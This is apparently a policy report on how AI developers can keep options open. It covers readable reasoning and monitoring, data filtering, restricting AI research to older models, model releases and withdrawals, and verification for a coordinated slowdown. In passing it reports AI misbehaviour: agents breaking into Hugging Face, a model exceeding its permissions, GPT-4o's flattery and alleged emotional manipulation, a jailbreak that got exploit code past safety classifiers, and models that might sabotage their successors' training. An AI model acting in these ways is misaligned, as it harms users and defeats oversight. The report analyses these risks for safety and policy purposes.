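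Estimates differ on how much performance a developer gives up by refusing to use looped transformers. Kahn reports studies in which they matched ordinary transformers with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. A commenter on the LessWrong post puts the gain for the largest looped model in the published research at only about 30 per cent more speed. The table converts these figures into research speed, assuming, as Gan does, that research speed grows with the square root of compute and that compute doubles every six months.

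| Compute the looped design saves | Work from the same chips | Speed of capability research | Time for chip growth to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (30% more speed) | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 2 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 20 months |

If the commenter is right, a developer loses little by refusing. At the upper end of Kahn's range, it would fall far behind a rival that didn't refuse. The cost of serving customers also depends on how scarce chips are. A developer with Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 would save at most $2.1 billion of the $2.38 billion it spent on compute for customers, or about 13 per cent of its revenue. But if customers want more than the company can supply, it could use the freed chips to sell more services, so refusing would cost it much more than $2.1 billion in lost sales.

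A legal cap on research compute could make unreadable designs more tempting, because efficiency would be one of the few remaining ways to speed up progress. A limit on each company's total risk would instead favor readable designs. The AI Futures Project argues that companies under such a limit would have a reason to coordinate on safer algorithms, even if those algorithms were ten times less efficient. This works only if risk assessors can judge how much safety a readable design adds.

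Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. Parts of such a standard already exist. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a design allows without writing it out, so that companies can disclose it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a reader can follow the reasoning and how much of it the text covers. OpenAI has published many of its tests and added results for older models, so outsiders can follow the trend.

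A developer that regrets an unreadable design can return to an ordinary transformer, since the knowledge of how to build one will still exist, but it would need a new training run and would have to accept higher running costs. Alternatively, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. Several commenters on the LessWrong post had tried decoding the internal state of small looped models after each loop, with some success. One found that for over 95 per cent of tokens the output was the same after every loop, so a monitor could concentrate on the rest. But decoding doesn't show why an output changed, and the commenters who compared it with written reasoning expected it to be a worse guide.

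### Is readable reasoning too brittle to protect?

Some people doubt that any of this is worth much sacrifice. One commenter on the LessWrong post quotes the view that readable reasoning is "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety" and that coordinating everyone around it would be a terrible strategy. The commenter is undecided, but adds that reading a model's reasoning may give people a false sense that they understand the model, and that without readable reasoning they might see the risks they are taking more accurately.

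The decline in Astra's readability strengthens this view, because if readability falls as models improve, refusing looped designs may only postpone the loss. The same commenter accepts, though, that scaling up AI at the same pace with no monitoring would clearly be worse. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, has written that such monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to Gizmodo.

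The disagreement is partly about whether readable reasoning would be the only safeguard. In the worked example at the start, deploying a model is worth 2 + 15*u*, where *u* is the chance that the developer withdraws it if it is harmful, and waiting is worth 8. Suppose readable reasoning adds 0.3 to *u*. If the developer has no other safeguard, deployment is worth 6.5, so the developer should wait and gains nothing from readability. If other safeguards already give a *u* of 0.5, readability raises the value of deployment from 9.5 to 14. The sceptics are right that a brittle method can't justify deployment by itself, but a developer with those other safeguards should still give up as much as 4.5 to keep reasoning readable.

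Readable reasoning gives a developer time to find other ways of checking its models, and the more brittle that readability is, the less time the developer should expect to have. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving readability a core research goal, but says that the Astra results underscore the need for methods that look beyond the written reasoning. Those methods are easier to develop while people can still compare the methods' findings with what a model writes.

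### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Monitoring is less important if a model doesn't know how to do the harmful thing. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text, then either train it to refuse dangerous requests or try to suppress its dangerous knowledge. Anyone who has the weights can undo such protection with further training, often with a few hundred small adjustments to the weights.

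O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that had never read the dangerous material would be harder to corrupt. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Software searched each document for terms typical of papers on risky biology and flagged fewer than 10 per cent of them. In the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored about half. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training.

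O'Brien and colleagues used public multiple-choice questions to test harmless biology that overlaps with weapons knowledge, rather than weapons knowledge itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of these questions right, so they removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and on this the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

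The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the best existing protection applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened one of those existing protections but had no effect on the filtered models.

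Ten thousand steps isn't a high barrier in absolute terms, since the retraining took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good data would be a bigger obstacle than computing. The dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data might be much harder to assemble. They caution that nobody knows well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the harm it could do.

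A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it gets from a prompt or finds with a search tool. Adding a method that disrupts the model's processing of such material helped, but no combination of defences resisted attacks that combined retraining with supplied documents. The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the team tested only one field of knowledge.

Filtering training data may not work for every kind of harm. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which a model learns from relatively few documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. They also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, using documents with deliberate errors, but the models often did better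 on the biology questions as a result, perhaps because even wrong biology made them more familiar with the subject.

Filtering training data helps keep options open because knowledge is easier to add to a model than to remove. A developer that keeps its model on its own machines can connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted scientists only. If the danger turns out to be small, the developer can train the model on the missing material. A developer that didn't filter has no equally reliable way to remove the knowledge later, except by training the model again without it. If the model has open weights, retraining would not affect the copies already in use.

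Filtering itself takes few resources, but the strict filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, and standard tests might miss some of what the model lost. A vaccine researcher, for example, may want the knowledge that the filter removes. Rivals can also easily undermine the restraint by publishing an unfiltered model of similar ability, which people looking for dangerous knowledge can use instead. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Filtering at one company therefore limits what its own model can contribute to an attack, but it fully protects the public only if every comparable model also lacks the knowledge.

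### Using only older models for AI research

A readable, carefully filtered model could still make its successor serve the older model's aims if the developer lets it write the successor's training code and grade the results. The successor could then do the same to the next model. If the developer found out several generations later, it would have to work out which of its models and records it could still trust.

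The AI Futures Project proposes a rule against this, as an alternative to the compute shares discussed earlier. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months before, perhaps nine. This would delay when AI systems could sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. The public would probably also get each new model before its developer used it for AI research, giving outsiders months to discover its faults.

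The project expects the rule to allow faster progress at low capability levels than its compute shares would, and slower progress at high ones. It also expects a larger effect if takeoff is fast. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their ability, *A*, grows in proportion to the ability of the models doing the work. Under the rule, those are the models of nine months ago:

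dA/dt = k × A(t − 9)

Here *t* is time in months and *k* is set so that ability would double at the stated rate without the rule.

| Doubling time without the rule | Doubling time with it | Ability of the permitted models relative to the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 23 months | 77% |
| 9 months | 14 months | 64% |
| 3 months | 7 months | 42% |

The rule changes little when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one, but it more than halves the speed of fast progress. As the AI Futures Project points out, people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, since they should expect the rule to have little effect. The rule's effect also shrinks somewhat as progress slows, because the gap between old and new models narrows. If ability is doubling every three months, the permitted models start out only an eighth as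 capable as the newest, but they settle at 42 per cent once progress slows.

Companies could still have to give up a lot of performance. In April 2026, a company would have had to give up a model that achieved a 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test of making AI training code run faster. It would have had to use a model from July 2025 or earlier, when its models' speed-up was probably still much closer to threefold. If the rule also covered safety research, it would slow that research too. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but says there should be no exemptions if they make the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse.

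To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide from a model's activity whether it is helping with AI research. Some cases would be easy, such as an agent running training experiments on its own. Others would be harder to judge. For example, a researcher might ask the newest model to fix a general software bug and then use that software to train models. A company could also label its capability work as safety research. The project suggests avoiding disputes over that label by requiring a minimum amount of published safety research and banning AI-assisted safety research outside that minimum. According to the project, auditors could learn to make the remaining judgements with practice.

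They would also need to define when a model has finished training. If every small update restarted the nine months, companies might stop fixing faults in the models they rely on, but if no update did, a company could keep improving a model indefinitely and still count it as old. And because the newest models would be on sale to the public, a contractor could use one for research and sell the results to the developer, much as in the data-selling loophole in the inference minimum.

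Foreign rivals could ignore the rule. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months. If that is right, a nine-month rule that applied only in the United States would leave American researchers using weaker models than Chinese companies had already built. American companies would still have more chips and newer models to sell. The project also argues that slower American progress would slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods.

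A government could lift the rule in a day if the lead were disappearing, because the newer models would already exist. In the example where ability doubles every three months, lifting it would immediately make research about 2.4 times as fast. As with a compute limit, lowering the required age in stages would make that jump smaller. Breaking the rule would be much harder to recover from if a newer model had already interfered with its successors. The company would have to return to a model from before the interference and repeat the work, so it would need to keep older models, their training data and records of which systems had worked on what.

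## Which releases can be taken back, and what does delay buy?

A developer that has kept its older models can go back to one if a new model turns out badly, but only if it can also withdraw the new model from the people who have it. Whether it can depends on how it released the model and how long people have been using it.

### From internal use to open weights

A new model usually reaches people in stages, and the company that developed it gives up some control at each one. The company's own staff and AI agents use the model first. The company may then give it to a few chosen partners, and later sell access to anyone through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the company's servers. Some companies also publish the weights.

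| Stage | What the developer can still change | What it can take back | What it can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Everything | The model, at once, unless someone has stolen the weights or an agent has copied them elsewhere | All activity, if it keeps records |
| Selected partners | The model, its safeguards and the list of partners | Access, within hours, but not what partners have learned | Partners' requests, as far as contracts allow |
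| Paid access through its servers | The model, its safeguards and who may buy | Access, within hours, at a cost to everyone who relies on it | Customers' requests, mostly with software because there are so many |
| Open weights | Only later versions | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Only what users choose to reveal |

Internal use already carries risk. OpenAI's own agents, not a customer's, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A model that only staff can use may also be very dangerous if stolen. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes an internal Anthropic model that found flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems and combined them into working attacks. Anthropic told the software makers, and Google fixed 62 flaws in Chrome alone. The public benefited from a model it couldn't use, but until the fixes were released, anyone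 who stole the model could have used it to find the same attacks.

Holding back a release removes the risks posed by customers' use of the model, but leaves the risks from theft, from the company's own agents, and from using the model to build its successors.

At every release stage before open weights, outsiders see much less than the developer does, and they may see least just before a major decision. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can make a cheap, reversible patch or a costly change of direction, and can also choose how often to publish information about its product's performance and safety. If pausing publication is cheap enough, the company stops publishing when it is close to a decision. This is theory, but it suggests that regulators shouldn't rely on voluntary reports to learn when a developer is about to do something it can't easily reverse.

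### Taking back GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version began praising whatever users told it, even plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update a few days later, according to *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome. The company still had the earlier version, and hardly anyone had grown fond of the new one yet.

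Removing the whole model was much harder. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users in an online question session with Sam Altman complained that the new model was stupider and asked for the old one back. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had become attached to the model and its eagerness to please. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had needed more time to move their work to other models.

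OpenAI could have switched off either version in hours. But the April rollback returned people to a familiar version, while the August removal took away one they had been using for up to 15 months.

The company then tried a partial withdrawal. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT switched to a different model when a conversation turned emotional or sensitive, even if they had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. Users started a petition against this too, even though it replaced the model only for the riskiest conversations.

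Meanwhile, families had begun to sue OpenAI. Seven more lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions during long conversations. If those allegations are right, the users' attachment that made the model hard to withdraw was also part of the harm. The worked example at the start of this report treated the loss from withdrawal (5) and the loss from a harmful model (80) as independent. For a model that people confide in, both losses may grow the longer it stays available.

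OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Supporters replied that ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models automatically and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, despite a petition that had nearly 24,000 signatures by October and a vigil outside its headquarters. Shortly before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were already trying to build their own versions.

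OpenAI gave business customers more time. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the models would stay in the API. ITHome reports that the oldest API version of GPT-4o was due to be retired in October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 for the full API shutdown. If OpenAI keeps to that date, withdrawing GPT-4o will have taken about 17 months from the first attempt.

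OpenAI was retiring an old product and had no need to hurry, so an emergency withdrawal would go faster. Still, withdrawing a model may be harder in its second year than in its first week. A developer could make it easier by announcing an end date at launch and keeping an acceptable replacement available throughout.

OpenAI should also keep the retired GPT-4o model. In July 2026 a coalition of the model's supporters asked OpenAI to publish the weights or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. Storing a model costs very little, and investigators may later want to study how it treated its users. Deletion can't be undone, whereas keeping the weights leaves OpenAI free to delete them later.

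### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after putting it on sale. The company had released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

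Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days later. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the reason. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

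The safeguards are classifiers, small AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique only got into this safety margin. A new classifier now blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses ordinary coding requests more often.

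If this account is right, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers, because the weaker models stayed on sale. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, although it reports that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards also found them extremely strong. But the comparison with weaker models came after the order, and suspending first and investigating afterwards can be right when a suspension has few drawbacks and the possible harm is large.

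This withdrawal was more disruptive than it needed to be. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. A developer that wants a usable right to withdraw should therefore be able to withdraw a model from some customers, or for some tasks, without shutting it down for everyone. Anthropic's other models reduced the disruption, since customers could go back to one they had been using the week before.

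The episode also showed that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before someone acts. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure. A developer could write an agreed scale like this into a stopping rule in advance, without having to predict the particular jailbreak.

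### Copies that nobody can recall

If Fable 5's weights had been public, the order would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded them. A developer that regrets publishing weights can close its download page and ask other sites to do the same, which keeps the model from some casual users. But the classifiers on the developer's servers don't check requests to copies running elsewhere.

That permanence is why some GPT-4o users want its weights, since no company could take the model from them again. The coalition that wrote to OpenAI pointed out that OpenAI's own safety report had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. That is a good argument about those dangers, especially now that much stronger models are free to download. But it doesn't address the claims about emotional manipulation, and if the weights were published, OpenAI could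 no longer send sensitive conversations to another model.

An irreversible release can still be the right choice if the remaining chance of harm is low enough, which in the worked example meant below one in eight. A developer can lower that chance by selling access through its servers for a year and watching what happens before it publishes the weights. During that year, it mostly gives up what outsiders would have done with the weights, such as safety research that needs direct access.

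In 2019 OpenAI released its text-writing model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. It reported no strong evidence of misuse during that time, but outsiders had already published their own replica of the full model in August.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In a process called distillation, a customer can send the model hundreds of thousands of questions and train another model to give similar answers. The copy may be worse overall but still pick up much of one particular skill. If the customer publishes the copy's weights, the developer can't recall those either.

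Developers can limit how many requests a customer makes, ban accounts that seem to be collecting answers to train other models, and hide the model's chain of thought, which is excellent training material. Hiding it also stops outside researchers from checking it for signs of trouble. Releasing a model to a few hundred partners leaks much less than selling it to millions of customers, because the developer knows who the partners are and can notice if one starts collecting answers in bulk.

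### What the Mythos partners fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way to give defenders a head start. It had found that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it expected other companies to have similar models soon. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

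The partners found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's first progress update, reports that by 22 May they had found more than ten thousand that they considered serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and it counts all flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

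The public record is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in this software. The figures below are as of 2 November 2026 and include flaws found with other Claude models.

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
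| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, and a fix protects only the people who install it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026) brought that count to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it isn't neutral, but Anthropic's own count of fixes is also small.

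By May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or 14 per cent. Anthropic said this was partly because most of the reports were recent, and it expected many more fixes soon. More fixes did come, but new reports came just as fast. The November figure covers flaws of every severity, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

VulnCheck noted in early September that Anthropic had counted 421 fixes. Maintainers fixed about 208 more vulnerabilities over the next eight weeks, while Claude models found nearly 12,000 new candidate vulnerabilities. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to fix everything already reported, even if Anthropic stopped looking today. Some reports will turn out to be mistaken or trivial, which would shorten the queue, though someone still has to read them.

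Anthropic says the bottleneck is people. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Maintainers were already struggling with poor AI-generated reports from elsewhere, and Anthropic's aren't always good. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

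Companies that fix their own code were much faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, these companies used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to fix over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as the maintainers had fixed by November.

All these numbers measure repairs, but the head start was meant to prevent attacks. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It may be right, but attackers would also have used few of the flaws if the head start had worked, so the low count isn't enough to tell whether the company exaggerated.

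VulnCheck counts the more than 1,600 duplicate findings against the project. The duplicates could also mean that other people are finding the same flaws independently. If so, attackers could find them too, and the flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet reported are a growing risk.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) made a different complaint, that the company refused to release details and expected everyone to trust it. Publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic's ledger lists a code computed from the details of each finding. Nobody can work out the details from the code, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company hasn't altered the finding. This proves that the finding existed, but not that it was a serious flaw.

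Delay also gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of people working on them. The launch made the same class of model available to the public nine weeks after Glasswing began. On 2 June, a week before the launch, Anthropic still wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week seems unlikely to have made the difference. At the launch, Anthropic said that probably no model can ever be completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it seems to have settled for safeguards it thought were good enough. That may have been reasonable, but a developer that delays until it meets a certain standard should say what the standard is before the pressure to launch builds.

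### How long a head start lasts

A restricted release protects people only until someone else releases a similar model without the restrictions. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Measured lags are shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models are about four months behind the leading ones, and the UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

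With those lags, counting from 7 April, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November 2026. Maintainers had fixed 421 open-source flaws about a month into that window and 629 near the end. So if Mythos Preview was typical, defenders of open-source software could expect to have fixed roughly a tenth of the reported flaws by the time anyone could download a model that could find them. It may not have been typical, because lags vary from model to model, and a sudden jump in one skill could take more or less time to copy. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, according to the vendor newsletter HaystackID, though the date alone doesn't show that it matched Mythos Preview.

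The number of flaws fixed in time is roughly

repairs per month × months of head start

A developer has little control over how many months a delay provides, which depends mostly on its rivals, but it can do more to get flaws fixed in that time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The free use can help people write fixes as well as find flaws, and Anthropic has since said it will shift its support towards fixing. Still, the support went mainly to finding flaws, which Mythos had already made easy. Paying more people to check reports and write fixes would probably have protected the public more than restricting the model for another month.

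Starting repairs earlier would also help. Anthropic's unreleased model found browser flaws, which shows that a developer can begin repairs while a model is still in internal use, before rivals learn from a public announcement what is possible.

OpenAI has tried withholding an ability instead of a whole model. When it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. This approach makes waiting much easier, because customers can use the model for everything else in the meantime. It also relies entirely on refusals, as the release of Fable 5 does, because the public model still has the dangerous skill. Two months after the Astra release began, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a new product, GPT-6 Cyber.

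OpenAI held back the whole of Astra's successor. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's list of its latest models in November included GPT-6.1 Sol, but the newest Astra model was still GPT-6 Astra.

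Shelving an unreleased model avoids the trouble OpenAI had with GPT-4o, because no customers have to give anything up. The benefit depends on what OpenAI does next. A model that exceeds its permissions endangers the company's own systems as well as its customers, so keeping it for internal use would still put those systems at risk. If the fault comes from how OpenAI trains its models, holding this one back helps only if researchers use the time to find the cause.

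### Defenders outside the programme

By June 2026 roughly 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced this, it admitted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so it had reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Critics of restricted release argue that it leaves out nearly all defenders while giving already powerful companies an advantage. HaystackID suggests, for example, that insurers might come to charge higher premiums to organisations outside the programme.

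Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Apple or Google fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits without using Mythos. A hospital or small bank that runs custom software benefits less, because none of the partners will be looking for flaws in that software.

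Wider access would not have helped everyone equally. More people searching open-source software for flaws would have made the queue longer, because maintainers already couldn't keep up with the reports they had. The objection is much stronger for companies that own their code and employ people to fix it. Their 2,100 repairs with an ordinary model suggest that many of them could have used Mythos Preview well, but also that they could fix flaws without it.

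Anthropic has since widened access. Under a scheme announced on 6 October, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for a basic tier with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Only organisations can apply to simulate attacks on systems whose owners have given permission, and the least restricted tier is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and aircraft controls. This is a sensible way to restrict access because it lets in most people who can show a defensive purpose while keeping the riskiest uses rare.

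But it doesn't resolve the complaint about power, because every applicant still has to meet Anthropic's requirements, and Anthropic and the US government together vet each member of the least restricted tier. A company outside the programme might be competing with one inside it, and a foreign company has reason to keep the order of 12 June in mind. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and set a date for each restriction to end unless someone makes a new case for keeping it.

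How much power a restriction concentrates depends largely on how long it lasts and how much it covers. A nine-week advantage in finding software flaws is modest. If developers kept their best models back for years, the few organisations allowed to use them could pull far ahead in research, business and espionage. Power is most concentrated under internal use, where only the developer has the model. The objection that Glasswing favoured 200 organisations therefore applies more strongly to internal use, provided the developer is actually using the model.

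## Can the means to slow down be built in advance?

A company can hold back its own model, but its rivals can still finish theirs. Slowing the whole field requires each developer to trust that the others are slowing too, and the tools for checking this are still primitive. If governments wait to build these tools until they are sure they want a slowdown, they may have only crude measures available, such as shutting down data centres.

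Building the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them, so someone who thinks slowing down today would be a mistake can still want the ability to do it.

### Asking for the ability

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called Pacing the Frontier. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

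The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes a signatory who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". The letter does not specify what would trigger a slowdown or which tools a slowdown would need.

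Anthropic had made a fuller case in June, in the same post that reported its models' progress at speeding up training code. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expects it would slow or pause its own development if other developers near the frontier did so in a way everyone could verify. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is in front.

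The post argues that the problem is harder than arms control. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, it uses general-purpose equipment, and whoever keeps going while others pause could take the lead. The inspection systems and trust behind earlier treaties also took decades to build. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Its own conditional offer doesn't specify any of these yet, so nobody could hold the company to it.

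### Thresholds, and somewhere for the chips to go

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, tried to make the idea more precise in August 2026. It found good evidence that companies are automating AI research, but much weaker evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It therefore treats pacing as an if-then plan. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company's AI crossed a threshold, the government would encourage the company to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences.

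IFP's example thresholds include an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and a series of incidents in which misaligned models cause more than a set amount of harm. The plan changes nothing until a threshold is crossed, so it is less restrictive than a permanent minimum for safety or external inference. Even after that, AI might still improve much faster than it does now.

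A threshold has to be well below the level people fear. Suppose a model's ability in some dangerous skill doubles every month, and the government needs three months to measure it, agree on what the result means and get the chips moved. By then the ability will be eight times what it was at the threshold. IFP itself asks how much time policymakers would have.

IFP thinks the main value lies in planning together for the day after capabilities start to grow explosively, and it doesn't want the government or companies to commit to any set of guidelines yet. A plan that binds nobody is easy to make, but it has the weakness Adner and Levinthal found in business projects without stopping rules.

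### Auditors inside the companies

Auditors are probably the quickest tool to set up within one country. The AI Futures Project would place outside auditors in each company and give them about as much access as a trusted employee. They could read the records of individual computing jobs, talk to staff and test unreleased models, which should let them catch a company that moves chips from serving customers to research. The project thinks the US government could require domestic pacing now with almost no preparation, and IFP agrees that the threat of legal action may be enough domestically.

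Auditors can miss a facility that the company hasn't told them about, and they can't see what foreign rivals are doing. They also can't read everything, though AI systems could help them. A company might accept an AI auditor more readily than a person because operators can erase the AI's memory after the audit.

METR's work inside Anthropic shows that some of this is already possible. Choosing the auditors and negotiating their access takes the most time, and governments can do both before they need a slowdown.

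### Checking a rival who won't let you in

Countries that distrust each other are unlikely to let each other's auditors into their best laboratories. IFP describes several tools that would let one side check how the other uses its compute without seeing its secrets.

A meter on a data centre's power supply can help distinguish training from inference. During training, thousands of chips work in step, which produces large peaks in power use, while inference usually draws less power, and more evenly. Early evidence suggests the two are easy to tell apart if the operator isn't hiding anything. It is still unclear whether a meter would work if an operator disguised training as inference.

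A verifier can also spot-check the other side's computing jobs by repeating a random sample and seeing whether the results match. Like a tax audit, this can deter cheating without covering everything. If the verifier repeats 1 per cent of jobs and a developer has disguised 100 forbidden jobs as permitted ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. With 300, it is 95 per cent. A long training run has many steps, which gives the verifier many chances to detect cheating, but the verifier can only sample jobs that the developer has declared.

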